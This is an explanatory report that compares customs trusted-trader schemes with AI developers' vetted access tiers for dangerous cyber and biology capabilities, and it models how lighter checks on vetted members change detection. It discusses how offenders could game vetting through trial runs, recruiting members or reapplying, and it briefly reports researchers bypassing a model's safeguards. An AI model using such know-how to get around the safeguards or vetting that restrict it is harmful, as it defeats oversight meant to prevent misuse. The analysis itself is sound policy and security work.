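# Lessons from trusted-trader certification for tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities

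## How trusted-trader certification works

A trusted-trader scheme is a customs programme that gives certified companies lighter or faster checks in return for meeting set standards. Such a company is known internationally, and in EU law, as an authorised economic operator (AEO). The United States has run its scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), since 2001, and most large trading countries now have something similar.

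Customs authorities set up these schemes because they cannot inspect everything and need a basis for choosing which shipments to open. Goods worth about €241,000 cross the EU's external border every second, according to the European Court of Auditors' special report on the EU scheme, *Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti* (2023).

By the mid-1990s the more advanced customs administrations were ranking shipments by risk. Karlsson, who argues for trusted-trader schemes in *Back to the future of Customs*, recalls that the early systems looked at the goods and the customs procedure but paid too little attention to the company behind the shipment. Since "people commit fraud, not goods", officials added the company as an indicator and came to treat it as the most important one. They began studying a company's own systems and estimating how likely those systems were to produce errors, instead of judging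 each shipment separately. This method also identified low-risk companies. Customs could check those companies less, use the saved effort elsewhere, and offer the lighter checks as a reason to stay compliant.

### Origins

Sweden and a few other countries began developing partnerships of this kind in the 1980s. Companies entered voluntarily, assessed themselves against published criteria and let customs test their systems. Sweden later ran two schemes at once, Stairway for the quality of a company's supply chain and StairSec for its security. The Netherlands and Canada also had their own programmes. The founders meant these early schemes to cover every customs risk.

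The attacks of 11 September 2001 made security the priority. Cargo changes hands many times between a foreign factory and a US port, and the fear was that terrorists would use one of those handovers to put a weapon of mass destruction into a container, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs, began in November 2001, and Congress gave it a legal basis in the SAFE Port Act of 2006.

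An international standard followed in June 2005, when the World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body for customs administrations, adopted the SAFE Framework of Standards to Secure and Facilitate Global Trade. Its AEO programme dates from 2007, according to the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme*. The EU launched its scheme in 2008, building on a method for certifying reliable traders that Swedish and Dutch customs had developed together. Karlsson thinks the turn to security spread the idea around the world but, for some years, crowded out work on the benefits for companies.

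The EU scheme has two authorisations, AEOC for customs simplification and AEOS for security and safety, and a company may hold either or both. CTPAT's entry criteria are about security.

### From application to removal

Suppose a company imports furniture into the United States and, through a subsidiary, into the EU, and wants to be certified in both. In each, it deals with a certifier, the body that admits, checks and removes members.

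The subsidiary cannot shop around for a lenient certifier. It has to apply in the EU country where it keeps its main customs accounts and carries out at least part of the business concerned. If that country grants the status, customs authorities in all the others must recognise it. The criteria and the benefits depend on the type of authorisation, as the European Commission lists them:

| | AEOC (customs simplification) | AEOS (security and safety) |
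|---|---|---|
| **Criteria** | | |
| Compliance with customs and tax rules, no criminal offences related to the business | yes | yes |
| Appropriate record keeping | yes | yes |
| Financial solvency | yes | yes |
| Practical competence or professional qualifications | yes | no |
| Appropriate security and safety measures | no | yes |
| **Benefits** | | |
| Easier access to simplified customs procedures | yes | no |
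| Fewer physical and document checks | yes | yes |
| Advance notice of a check | for checks under customs law | for security checks |
| Priority when customs selects a shipment for a check | yes | yes |
| Right to request a particular place for the check | yes | yes |
| Recognition by partner countries outside the EU | no | yes |

The EU has just rewritten the law behind this procedure in its *Regulation* (2026) establishing a new Union Customs Code, dated 16 September 2026. The changes will take effect gradually, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the version that the member states' governments settled in August, sets the deadlines. Customs has 30 days to check that an application is complete, or up to 60 if it has to ask for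 more information. It then has 120 days to decide, and can normally take 30 more if it explains the delay. If customs misses the deadline, the company may treat the application as refused. Before refusing, customs must generally state its grounds and let the company respond, and the company can appeal.

An importer applying in the United States first describes in writing how it meets CTPAT's minimum security criteria, which fall under twelve headings, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, seals, physical access and staff training. Some criteria are quite concrete. For example, the company needs written procedures for issuing and controlling high-security seals, and a written process for screening business partners that includes checks for money laundering and terrorist funding. If the documents pass review by a CBP supply chain security specialist, the importer becomes a member.

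The company is now in Tier 1, which CBP calls "certified". It is conditionally entitled to benefits, though CBP need not have visited it yet. CBP visits during validation, its own check that a member does what its application says. By law CBP should complete validation within a year of certification "to the extent practicable". An importer that meets the minimum criteria on inspection moves up to Tier 2, "validated". Tier 3, "exceeding", is for members whose practices go beyond the minimum, with several overlapping layers of defence that managers actively monitor. The EU has no such provisional tier, and its customs authorities assess a company against all the criteria before granting the status.

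The tiers matter because of how CBP selects cargo. A computer system, the Automated Targeting System, applies a set of rules to every arriving shipment and produces a risk score. A higher score makes an inspection more likely. For a member's shipments CBP may lower the score, and may lower it further as the member rises:

| Tier | What CBP has established | Effect on a shipment's risk score |
|---|---|---|
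| 1, certified | The documents meet the minimum criteria | CBP may reduce it, on a conditional basis |
| 2, validated | A visit has confirmed the minimum criteria | CBP may reduce it further |
| 3, exceeding | Security practices go beyond the minimum | CBP may reduce it further still |

Membership is therefore one of several factors in whether CBP examines a shipment, and it never exempts a shipment from examination. CBP officers can examine any shipment for any reason they think necessary, and they run their own searches for purposes such as counternarcotics. The furniture importer can also expect faster lanes at some seaports and land crossings, and a CBP specialist it can call.

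Some of the benefits also apply outside the country that granted them. Under mutual recognition, one certifier accepts the status that another has granted, so that customs officers do not repeat each other's checks. Each certifier therefore relies on validations it did not carry out. GAO reports that CBP had signed 19 such arrangements, covering 45 countries, by July 2025. The EU had concluded nine by the end of 2022, including those with the United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, though the one with Andorra was not in force because the two sides had not exchanged data.

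CBP continues to monitor a company after admitting it. It must revalidate each member at least every four years. Between revalidations, headquarters staff check the previous day's seizure records for members involved in smuggling or other incidents. Field office specialists may also notice problems, and members can report their own.

In the EU the status has no expiry date, so it depends on continued monitoring. Companies do much of this themselves: they must keep checking that they still meet the criteria and tell customs without delay about anything that could affect their status. Under the new code, customs authorities must also carry out an in-depth review, including a site visit, at least every three years. The Council of the European Union presents this as a response to auditors and evaluators, who found that national practices differed and that monitoring was difficult. Customs authorities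 also closely monitor companies that have been in the EU for less than three years during the first year after they are granted the status.

The new code also creates a higher status, the "Trust and Check" trader. To get it, a company needs at least two years of regular customs business, and customs reviews three years of its data. The company must then open its electronic systems to customs and report the movement of its goods as close to real time as technology allows. Customs visits its sites at least every two years. In exchange, the trader may be able to release goods on behalf of customs, without an officer's involvement, and to pay duties later. The ordinary AEO status will remain available so that smaller companies are not shut out, according to the European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform*.

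If something goes wrong in the American half of the business, such as officers finding drugs in a container of chairs, a CTPAT specialist asks the importer for documents and may visit its premises. CBP's guidance provides for a formal "post-incident analysis", meant to establish who was at fault and what the penalty should be. CBP can then remove the importer from the scheme, or suspend it and reinstate it later. The law permits CBP to take these steps when a member falls short of the requirements, but does not compel it to.

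The EU text leaves customs less choice, at least on paper. An authority must revoke or amend a status when the company no longer meets the conditions or breaks its obligations. It must suspend the status while it is gathering the evidence for such a decision, or when it thinks the company should have time to fix a failing. A company that temporarily cannot meet the conditions can also ask for a suspension. Annulment is harsher than revocation because an annulled status normally counts as never having existed, while a revoked one ends only from the time of revocation. Annulment applies when customs granted the status on false or incomplete information, the company knew or should have known this, and the right information would have led to a different decision.

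### How large the schemes are

CTPAT had almost 11,000 members in August 2025. Importers made up 30 percent of them, while highway carriers on the Canadian border and foreign manufacturers each made up 18 percent. In fiscal year 2023, members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value. In July 2025, CBP had 157 staff running the programme, including those at headquarters, or about one for every 70 members. The programme's budget was $40.5 million in every fiscal year from 2020 to 2025.

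The EU scheme started with 512 authorisations in 2008, passed 10,000 in 2012 and peaked at 18,870 in 2020, before falling to 18,210 in 2022. Authorised operators were involved in 74 percent of the EU's imports and 83 percent of its exports in 2020, according to a Commission evaluation cited by the European Court of Auditors. Carriers, customs agents and warehouse keepers can hold the status as well as importers, so the share of goods brought in by certified importers may be lower than 74 percent.

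The World Customs Organization's *Compendium of Authorized Economic Operator Programmes* (2020) lists 71 trusted-trader programmes in operation, counting the EU's as one, and another 20 in preparation. In both the United States and the EU, certified companies are involved in more than half of imports, so a certifier that misjudges them relaxes checks on a large share of the goods entering its territory.

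### The same problem for AI developers

AI developers also have to sort the people they deal with. Some of a model's abilities, called hazardous capabilities, serve legitimate work but could also help cause serious harm. For example, the ability to find exploitable software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and criminals who use them to break in. Developers restrict hazardous capabilities with safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring they apply to a model's use. Safeguards that are the same for everyone will obstruct the engineer if they are strict or help the criminal if they are loose, and the wording of a request often does not reveal which of the two sent it. A developer can therefore do what customs did and look at the user as well as the request. It vets some users and places them in an access tier, a level of permission that determines which models or capabilities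 they can use and which refusals the developer lifts for them. The developer then acts as a certifier, which has to admit members, check them and remove them if necessary.

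## Who may use restricted AI capabilities today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run access tiers for cybersecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic also run them for biology. Most of these programmes began in 2026, and the developers revise them often, sometimes within weeks.

### OpenAI

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By June it had three levels, according to OpenAI's help pages. Ordinary users had the general model GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals. Organisations with further approval could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for authorised attacks such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

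The programme is now called Daybreak, also the name of OpenAI's wider suite of cybersecurity products. OpenAI launched the suite in May and added the two current tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. Organisations can apply for either tier, but individuals can apply only for Blue. Governments have their own application form.

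An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, on a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager, because the credential has to stay on a device from which nobody can copy it. The applicant must complete these steps before starting the identity check. The check runs through the verification company Persona and includes a government ID, "know-your-customer" checks of the kind banks use, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

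The identity check ties a real person to the account, and the passkey makes it harder for anyone else to use it. Biometric Update gave 1 September 2026 as the passkey deadline for existing members, while OpenAI's help page gives 1 October. A member who turns off the security setting or no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply. OpenAI has removed some individuals from Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply.

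An organisation applies through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI acknowledges in the application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and describes them as additional to its other safeguards.

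What a member gets depends on the model as well as the tier:

| OpenAI model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
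| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets the same refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra as the public does. OpenAI has said it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, but for now the researcher has to use a less restricted model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

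Approval alone does not change how a model responds. In an organisation, an administrator first has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and the user then has to turn it on for a given request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, this is a switch that is off by default. Software that connects to a model directly has to include a setting with the request, and on some models, requests without it get the standard safeguards. In customs, a certified importer's lower risk score applies without the importer asking each time, whereas a Daybreak member has to ask for the lighter treatment, so the member's other work can stay under the usual safeguards.

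Some safeguards remain even with Daybreak on. OpenAI may block a request, slow it or send it to a different model, and the model itself may refuse. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Daybreak does not include "zero data retention", in which the developer does not store what users send and receive. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber must connect from approved internet addresses, and those with zero data retention must also set up a separate form of safety processing.

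Ordinary members may not offer Daybreak to their own customers. Under a separate partner programme, approved companies can build Blue or Red into security products and services, as OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains.

### Anthropic

Anthropic first gave access to its most capable models to a short list of organisations and later opened applications. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group responsible for securing critical software. It aimed to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models reached the public or criminals, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company added 150 organisations from 15 countries in June, bringing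 the total to about 200, but declined to name the new ones. The public got Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as the same model with a block on dual-use cyber work, which could serve either defence or attack.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which previously covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The *Cyber Verification Program* page describes three tiers. All include recent Mythos models, but they differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards.

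Defense Access is for security operations, malware analysis and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals can apply, including people who maintain open-source software and "bug bounty hunters", who find flaws for rewards. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their registration details and attest to certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. About 50 organisations were testing a model in the spring, and independent researchers can now apply to use its successors, though with more safeguards than a professional attack team would face.

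Red Team Access allows authorised break-ins and the writing of exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. Anthropic asks them for evidence of a track record. A testing firm can qualify for consideration with one recognised proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm with no such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a recent redacted report, work order or client reference. A company's internal team has to document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

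Specialized Access covers attack testing of systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, for up to 25 users per organisation. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, since Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and sets no deadline. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for current models.

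While a Red Team or Specialized application is pending, Anthropic grants any lower tier the applicant qualifies for. This resembles CTPAT's first tier, where an importer receives some benefits before customs has visited it. CTPAT's tiers reflect how much a company has proved about its security, while Anthropic's also depend on what the applicant needs to do. A hospital with excellent security would have no reason to hold Red Team Access if nobody there tested systems by attacking them.

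Anthropic also considers where an applicant operates and whom it serves. In October it listed reasons for refusing access, including the risk that a member might divert the capabilities or be compelled to hand over access, and difficulty in confirming who an organisation is. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Once members are admitted, Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data to check for misuse, and people review the warnings from its automated systems. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal use. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data and several other activities. If an organisation exceeds its tier's user limit in Anthropic's developer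 console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

Some customers can also use Mythos without any of this vetting. In August Anthropic connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers on its Enterprise plan can run these scans but cannot give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic reasons that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. Restricting what users receive can therefore partly replace checking who they are. Anthropic is extending this approach to other companies' security products.

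### Google DeepMind

In July, Google DeepMind began a pilot for governments and trusted partners, built on a cybersecurity model called Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google had not published selection criteria at that stage, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September, with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Partners can use it in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Google gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program had more than 650 partners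 at launch.

Organisations apply to join Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program through their Google Cloud account team. The *Fairwind Program* page describes background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations, but does not define a bad record. Partners may use the model only for defence or academic research, including malware analysis, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form) and authorised simulated attacks. They may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track which employees use the model and how, and may not share or resell it.

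Google thus largely lets the partner choose individual users. OpenAI and Anthropic do much the same with organisations, whose administrators assign access to staff. The developer checks the organisation, which is then responsible for its employees.

### Biology

The biology programmes have stricter entry requirements. OpenAI offers organisations a tier for using its general models in biological research, and takes separate applications for GPT-Rosalind, a more capable life sciences model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to have a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, genomics, public health work and supervised teaching, but a member may do only the research described in its application.

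The contract also makes the member responsible for its own staff. The member must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders abusing their access, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend the member without a refund or demand more documents at any point.

Under a related scheme, OpenAI sponsors selected developers who build tools for biological defence. The scheme launched on 29 May, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays the access costs and supports projects such as early warning systems and diagnostics. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its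 services to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI.

Even Anthropic's highest cybersecurity access tier leaves its biology safeguards in place. In August 2026 its Fable models were still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers had to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was setting up a programme with the US government to let life sciences professionals use Mythos-class models, and that the first participants had enrolled. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program and describes it as invite-only.

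How many people need such a programme depends partly on how precise the public filter is, because researchers whose questions pass the filter don't need special access to ask them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. It later rewrote the filter's rules to let through more harmless work. IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by roughly 85 percent.

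### Earlier proposals

The idea of controlling who may use a powerful model is several years older than these programmes. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that developers should let people use such models through a controlled interface instead of handing over the model itself, so that the developer could limit what people did with it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out the computing power needed to train advanced models should be required to establish who their customers are, as banks are. Those checks would have applied to people building models, whereas today's programmes mostly check people who use finished ones.

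Developers also made exceptions by hand before they had formal tiers. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it let some users use models without certain output filters, after examining whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they followed its policies and how well they protected information.

### What governments do

The US government has both restricted access to these models and helped decide who gets it. When about 50 organisations had Mythos, Trump administration officials opposed a plan to add roughly 70 more, citing security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. One source also told the newspaper that wider use would take up computing resources and could interfere with the government's own use of the model. In June, Anthropic announced an expansion about twice the size of the one officials had opposed.

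On 12 June the Commerce Department used its legal powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic later said the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. DIGIT reported that by the time Anthropic launched its research product Claude Science later that month, the government had lifted the controls and the company was preparing to restore access.

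The order depended on a fact about users that Anthropic could not reliably check, so people the government did not want to exclude also lost access. The same problem could recur under the present tiers, because administrators at approved organisations add users themselves. To avoid another general shutdown, a developer would have to record in advance the facts a government is likely to ask about, such as each user's nationality and location.

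Government bodies also use restricted capabilities. Google gives them priority, and OpenAI has a separate application route for them and offered US federal agencies early access to GPT-Rosalind.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found the classifiers below the standard it thinks more capable models require. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of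 its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Amodei's statement about the pause concerns general release and doesn't address whether vetted members will get the new models in the meantime. They might, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations months before it had filters good enough for the public, and said in October that each tier of the Cyber Verification Program would include new models as they appeared. The program was still accepting applications on 2 December. If members do get the new models, membership will become more valuable, because outsiders will have no other way to use them.

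But the tiers depend on the same kind of filter. A Defense Access member is supposed to get help with checking a vulnerability but not with full exploit development, and Anthropic needs classifiers to tell those requests apart. Weak filters would therefore make it harder to enforce the limits between tiers, as well as those between members and the public. Anthropic could respond by limiting a new model to its most thoroughly vetted organisations, as it did with Project Glasswing.

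### Who decides, and what the developers leave out

In all of these programmes the developer makes the admission decision, although the US government takes part in some of Anthropic's:

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval unlocks | What stays in force | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on some general models | Other filters and refusals; internal use only | OpenAI |
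| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; specialised cyber models | As for Blue, with extra controls for GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals, organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for defensive work | Data retention by default; human review of warnings | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks and exploit development | As for Defense Access, with stricter account security | Anthropic |
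| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack testing of critical systems | As for Red Team Access, with managed devices | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments and organisations | A cybersecurity model and CodeMender | Partners track employees' use; no sharing | Google |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | General models for approved research | Duty to report misuse within 24 hours | OpenAI |
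| Anthropic, life sciences | By invitation | Mythos-class models for life sciences research | Not stated in the August announcement | Anthropic, which is setting it up with the US government |

An applicant refused access to restricted AI capabilities has less recourse than a company refused under the EU customs scheme. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity verification or explain the checks behind it, although some applicants can try again. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence.

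Figures on admissions are sparse. Google's count of more than 650 partners dates from September, and the total of about 200 organisations with Mythos dates from June, before Anthropic opened the model to wider applications. The OpenAI and Anthropic programme pages do not state how many members each tier has, how many applicants the company has refused, how many members it has removed or how many staff review applications. Outsiders therefore cannot compare staff with membership for Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program, as they can for CTPAT using figures GAO has published.

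## When lighter checks on members catch more misuse, and when they catch less

A trusted-trader scheme shifts customs' existing inspectors away from members' cargo and towards everyone else's. Customs then catches more contraband if little of it travels with members, and less if a lot of it does.

### The arithmetic

Suppose members account for a share t of all traffic. Customs inspects their shipments at rate a and other shipments at a higher rate b. It has enough staff to inspect a share B of all shipments, so:

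B = ta + (1 − t)b

Now suppose a share x of the illicit traffic travels with members. Customs then inspects this share of the illicit traffic:

I = xa + (1 − x)b

Without the scheme, customs would inspect everyone at rate B, and so would inspect a share B of the illicit traffic too. The difference between the two is:

I − B = (t − x)(b − a)

Since b is higher than a, the scheme catches more illicit traffic than uniform inspection only while x is below t. Some members can be dishonest, as long as members together carry a smaller share of illicit traffic than of all traffic.

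In the example below, members account for half of all traffic, close to CTPAT members' share of US imports by value. The inspection rates are illustrative. In both versions of the scheme, customs inspects 5% of all shipments.

| Share of illicit traffic travelling with members (x) | Illicit traffic inspected: members 2%, others 8% | Illicit traffic inspected: members 4%, others 6% | Illicit traffic inspected: everyone 5% |
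|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 5% |

With the wider gap between the two rates, customs gains more when members are mostly clean and loses more when they are not.

The calculation assumes that every illicit item does equal harm and that an inspection is equally likely to find it in either group. It also assumes that customs uses the effort it saves to inspect non-members. If customs cut the members' rate to 2 percent and left everyone else's at 5 percent, it could never inspect more than 5 percent of the illicit traffic, whatever x was. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) describes the same condition for trusted-traveller programmes, which give vetted air passengers lighter screening. Such a programme can improve security even if some attackers get into it, but only if the savings go into screening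 everyone else and many travellers take part.

Customs cannot read x from its seizures, because it inspects members less often. In the version with inspection rates of 2 percent for members and 8 percent for others, when members carry 80 percent of the illicit traffic, they account for only half of what inspectors find. Members also account for half of all traffic, so an official comparing the two figures might think they are an average risk, although the scheme catches much less than uniform inspection would. To correct for this, the official would have to divide each group's finds by its inspection rate, and this works only if customs picks shipments at random within each group.

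### How offenders respond

Offenders who know about the lighter checks have a reason to seek them out, which raises x. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, analyzed this problem in CAPS, a US computer system that flagged some airline passengers for a closer search. CAPS picked out risky passengers instead of trusted ones, but it also checked one group less than the other.

In one scenario, a terrorist group sends an unarmed member on a flight to see whether the screening system flags that person. If it does, the group tries someone else. Once a member has repeatedly passed without being flagged, the group sends that person on the real attack. The method works because passengers can tell when they have had extra screening.

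Chakrabarti and Strauss supposed that an airport could closely search 8 percent of passengers, and that a close search caught an attacker 75 percent of the time and ordinary screening 25 percent. If the airport chose all 8 percent at random, it would catch 29 percent of attackers. If it chose 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, as it might under CAPS, it would do better only if the profile flagged more than 6 percent of attackers, that is, if it flagged attackers more often than passengers in general. This is the same condition as x being below t. The airport would have a 26 percent chance of catching an attacker whom the profile never flags. In computer simulations with profiles of varying accuracy, four trial flights without a flag were enough to make CAPS worse than random selection.

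In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) reply that a trial flight can also deter an attacker. They imagine a lone attacker who will go ahead only with at least a 25 percent chance of success. Ordinary screening would stop the attacker 20 percent of the time and a close search 85 percent of the time, and the system has a 60 percent chance of flagging the attacker for a close search. Without a trial flight, the attacker's chance of success is 41 percent, so the attack goes ahead. With a trial flight, there is a 60 percent chance that the attacker gets flagged and gives up, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32 percent.

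But the result depends heavily on the group having only one recruit. If it has a second, whom the system scores independently, it has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one who isn't flagged. Its chance of success is then 51 percent, higher than without any trial flights. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that the scores are independent, since intelligence services may know that the recruits are connected. A certifier has the same reason to look for links between applicants, such as shared owners or addresses.

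A company knows whether it is a CTPAT member without sending a trial shipment, and an AI user knows which tier they are in, so the difficulty for an offender is getting in. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, consider three ways terrorists could do this: applying themselves, tricking or forcing an innocent member into carrying a weapon, and recruiting an existing member. Each has an equivalent in customs, and CBP's daily search of seizure records for members' names suggests that it expects some offenders to succeed.

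### How far vetting and random checks help

Defenders of these schemes answer that vetting makes the lightly checked group hard to join. Jackson and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. In their model, 100 attackers a year try to get through airport security, and uniform screening misses 20 of them. A trusted-traveller programme moves some screening effort from members to everyone else, keeping the total constant. Extra effort always catches more attackers, but with diminishing returns. Attackers who fail the vetting go back to the ordinary queue.

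The next table gives the results when half the travelling public applies. The weaker vetting also rejects 20 percent of innocent applicants, and the stronger vetting 10 percent. In each case the programme cuts members' screening by whatever amount works best.

| Share of attackers who apply | Attackers who get through, if vetting rejects 70% of those who apply | Attackers who get through, if vetting rejects 90% of those who apply |
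|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| All | 19.6 | 13.3 |

The programme helps a little even when every attacker applies and the vetting is weak. In that case 30 percent of attackers (x) and 40 percent of travellers (t) are members, so x is still below t. If only a quarter of the public applied, t would fall to 20 percent, which is below x, and any cut in members' screening would let more attackers through.

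The programme can also do harm when x is below t, if it cuts members' screening too far. The figure of 19.6 requires a cut of only about a sixth. A cut of three-quarters, the largest that Jackson and colleagues consider, would let about 26 attackers through by their formula, compared with 20 without the programme. A certifier rarely knows how many offenders are applying, so starting with a small cut would be safer.

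Vetting deters more when a failed application has consequences. Jackson and colleagues suggest in-person interviews and checks on an applicant's contacts, because terrorists may fear arrest or exposing others in their group. If a refused applicant can reapply, as Anthropic allows after seven days, an offender loses little unless the developer recognises the same person or organisation the next time.

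An offender also has to pass vetting only once but benefits from lighter checks every time. In the customs example with inspection rates of 2 and 8 percent, a smuggler sending one shipment has a 98 percent chance of avoiding inspection as a member and a 92 percent chance as a non-member. Vetting that exposed about 6 percent of smugglers would cancel this advantage. If a smuggler sends ten shipments and needs all of them to avoid inspection, the chances are 82 percent as a member and 43 percent as a non-member, so vetting would have to expose almost half of such smugglers. Certifiers therefore need to keep checking members who use their status often.

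Some random inspection of members limits what offenders can gain by joining. Jackson and colleagues never let members' screening fall below a quarter of the usual level, partly to protect against attackers who trick or threaten innocent members. In the customs table, raising the members' rate from 2 to 4 percent reduces the damage when x is high, but also removes more than half of the gain when x is 10 percent.

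Lighter checks may make only a small difference in either direction. Schneier (2016), in *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*, quotes a risk analysis of the main US trusted-traveller programme. The analysis found that randomly moving people between the PreCheck and standard queues had little effect on security. It also found that PreCheck improved risk reduction by perhaps up to 1 percent under most realistic assumptions, and worsened it by about 0.1 percent under the worst assumptions.

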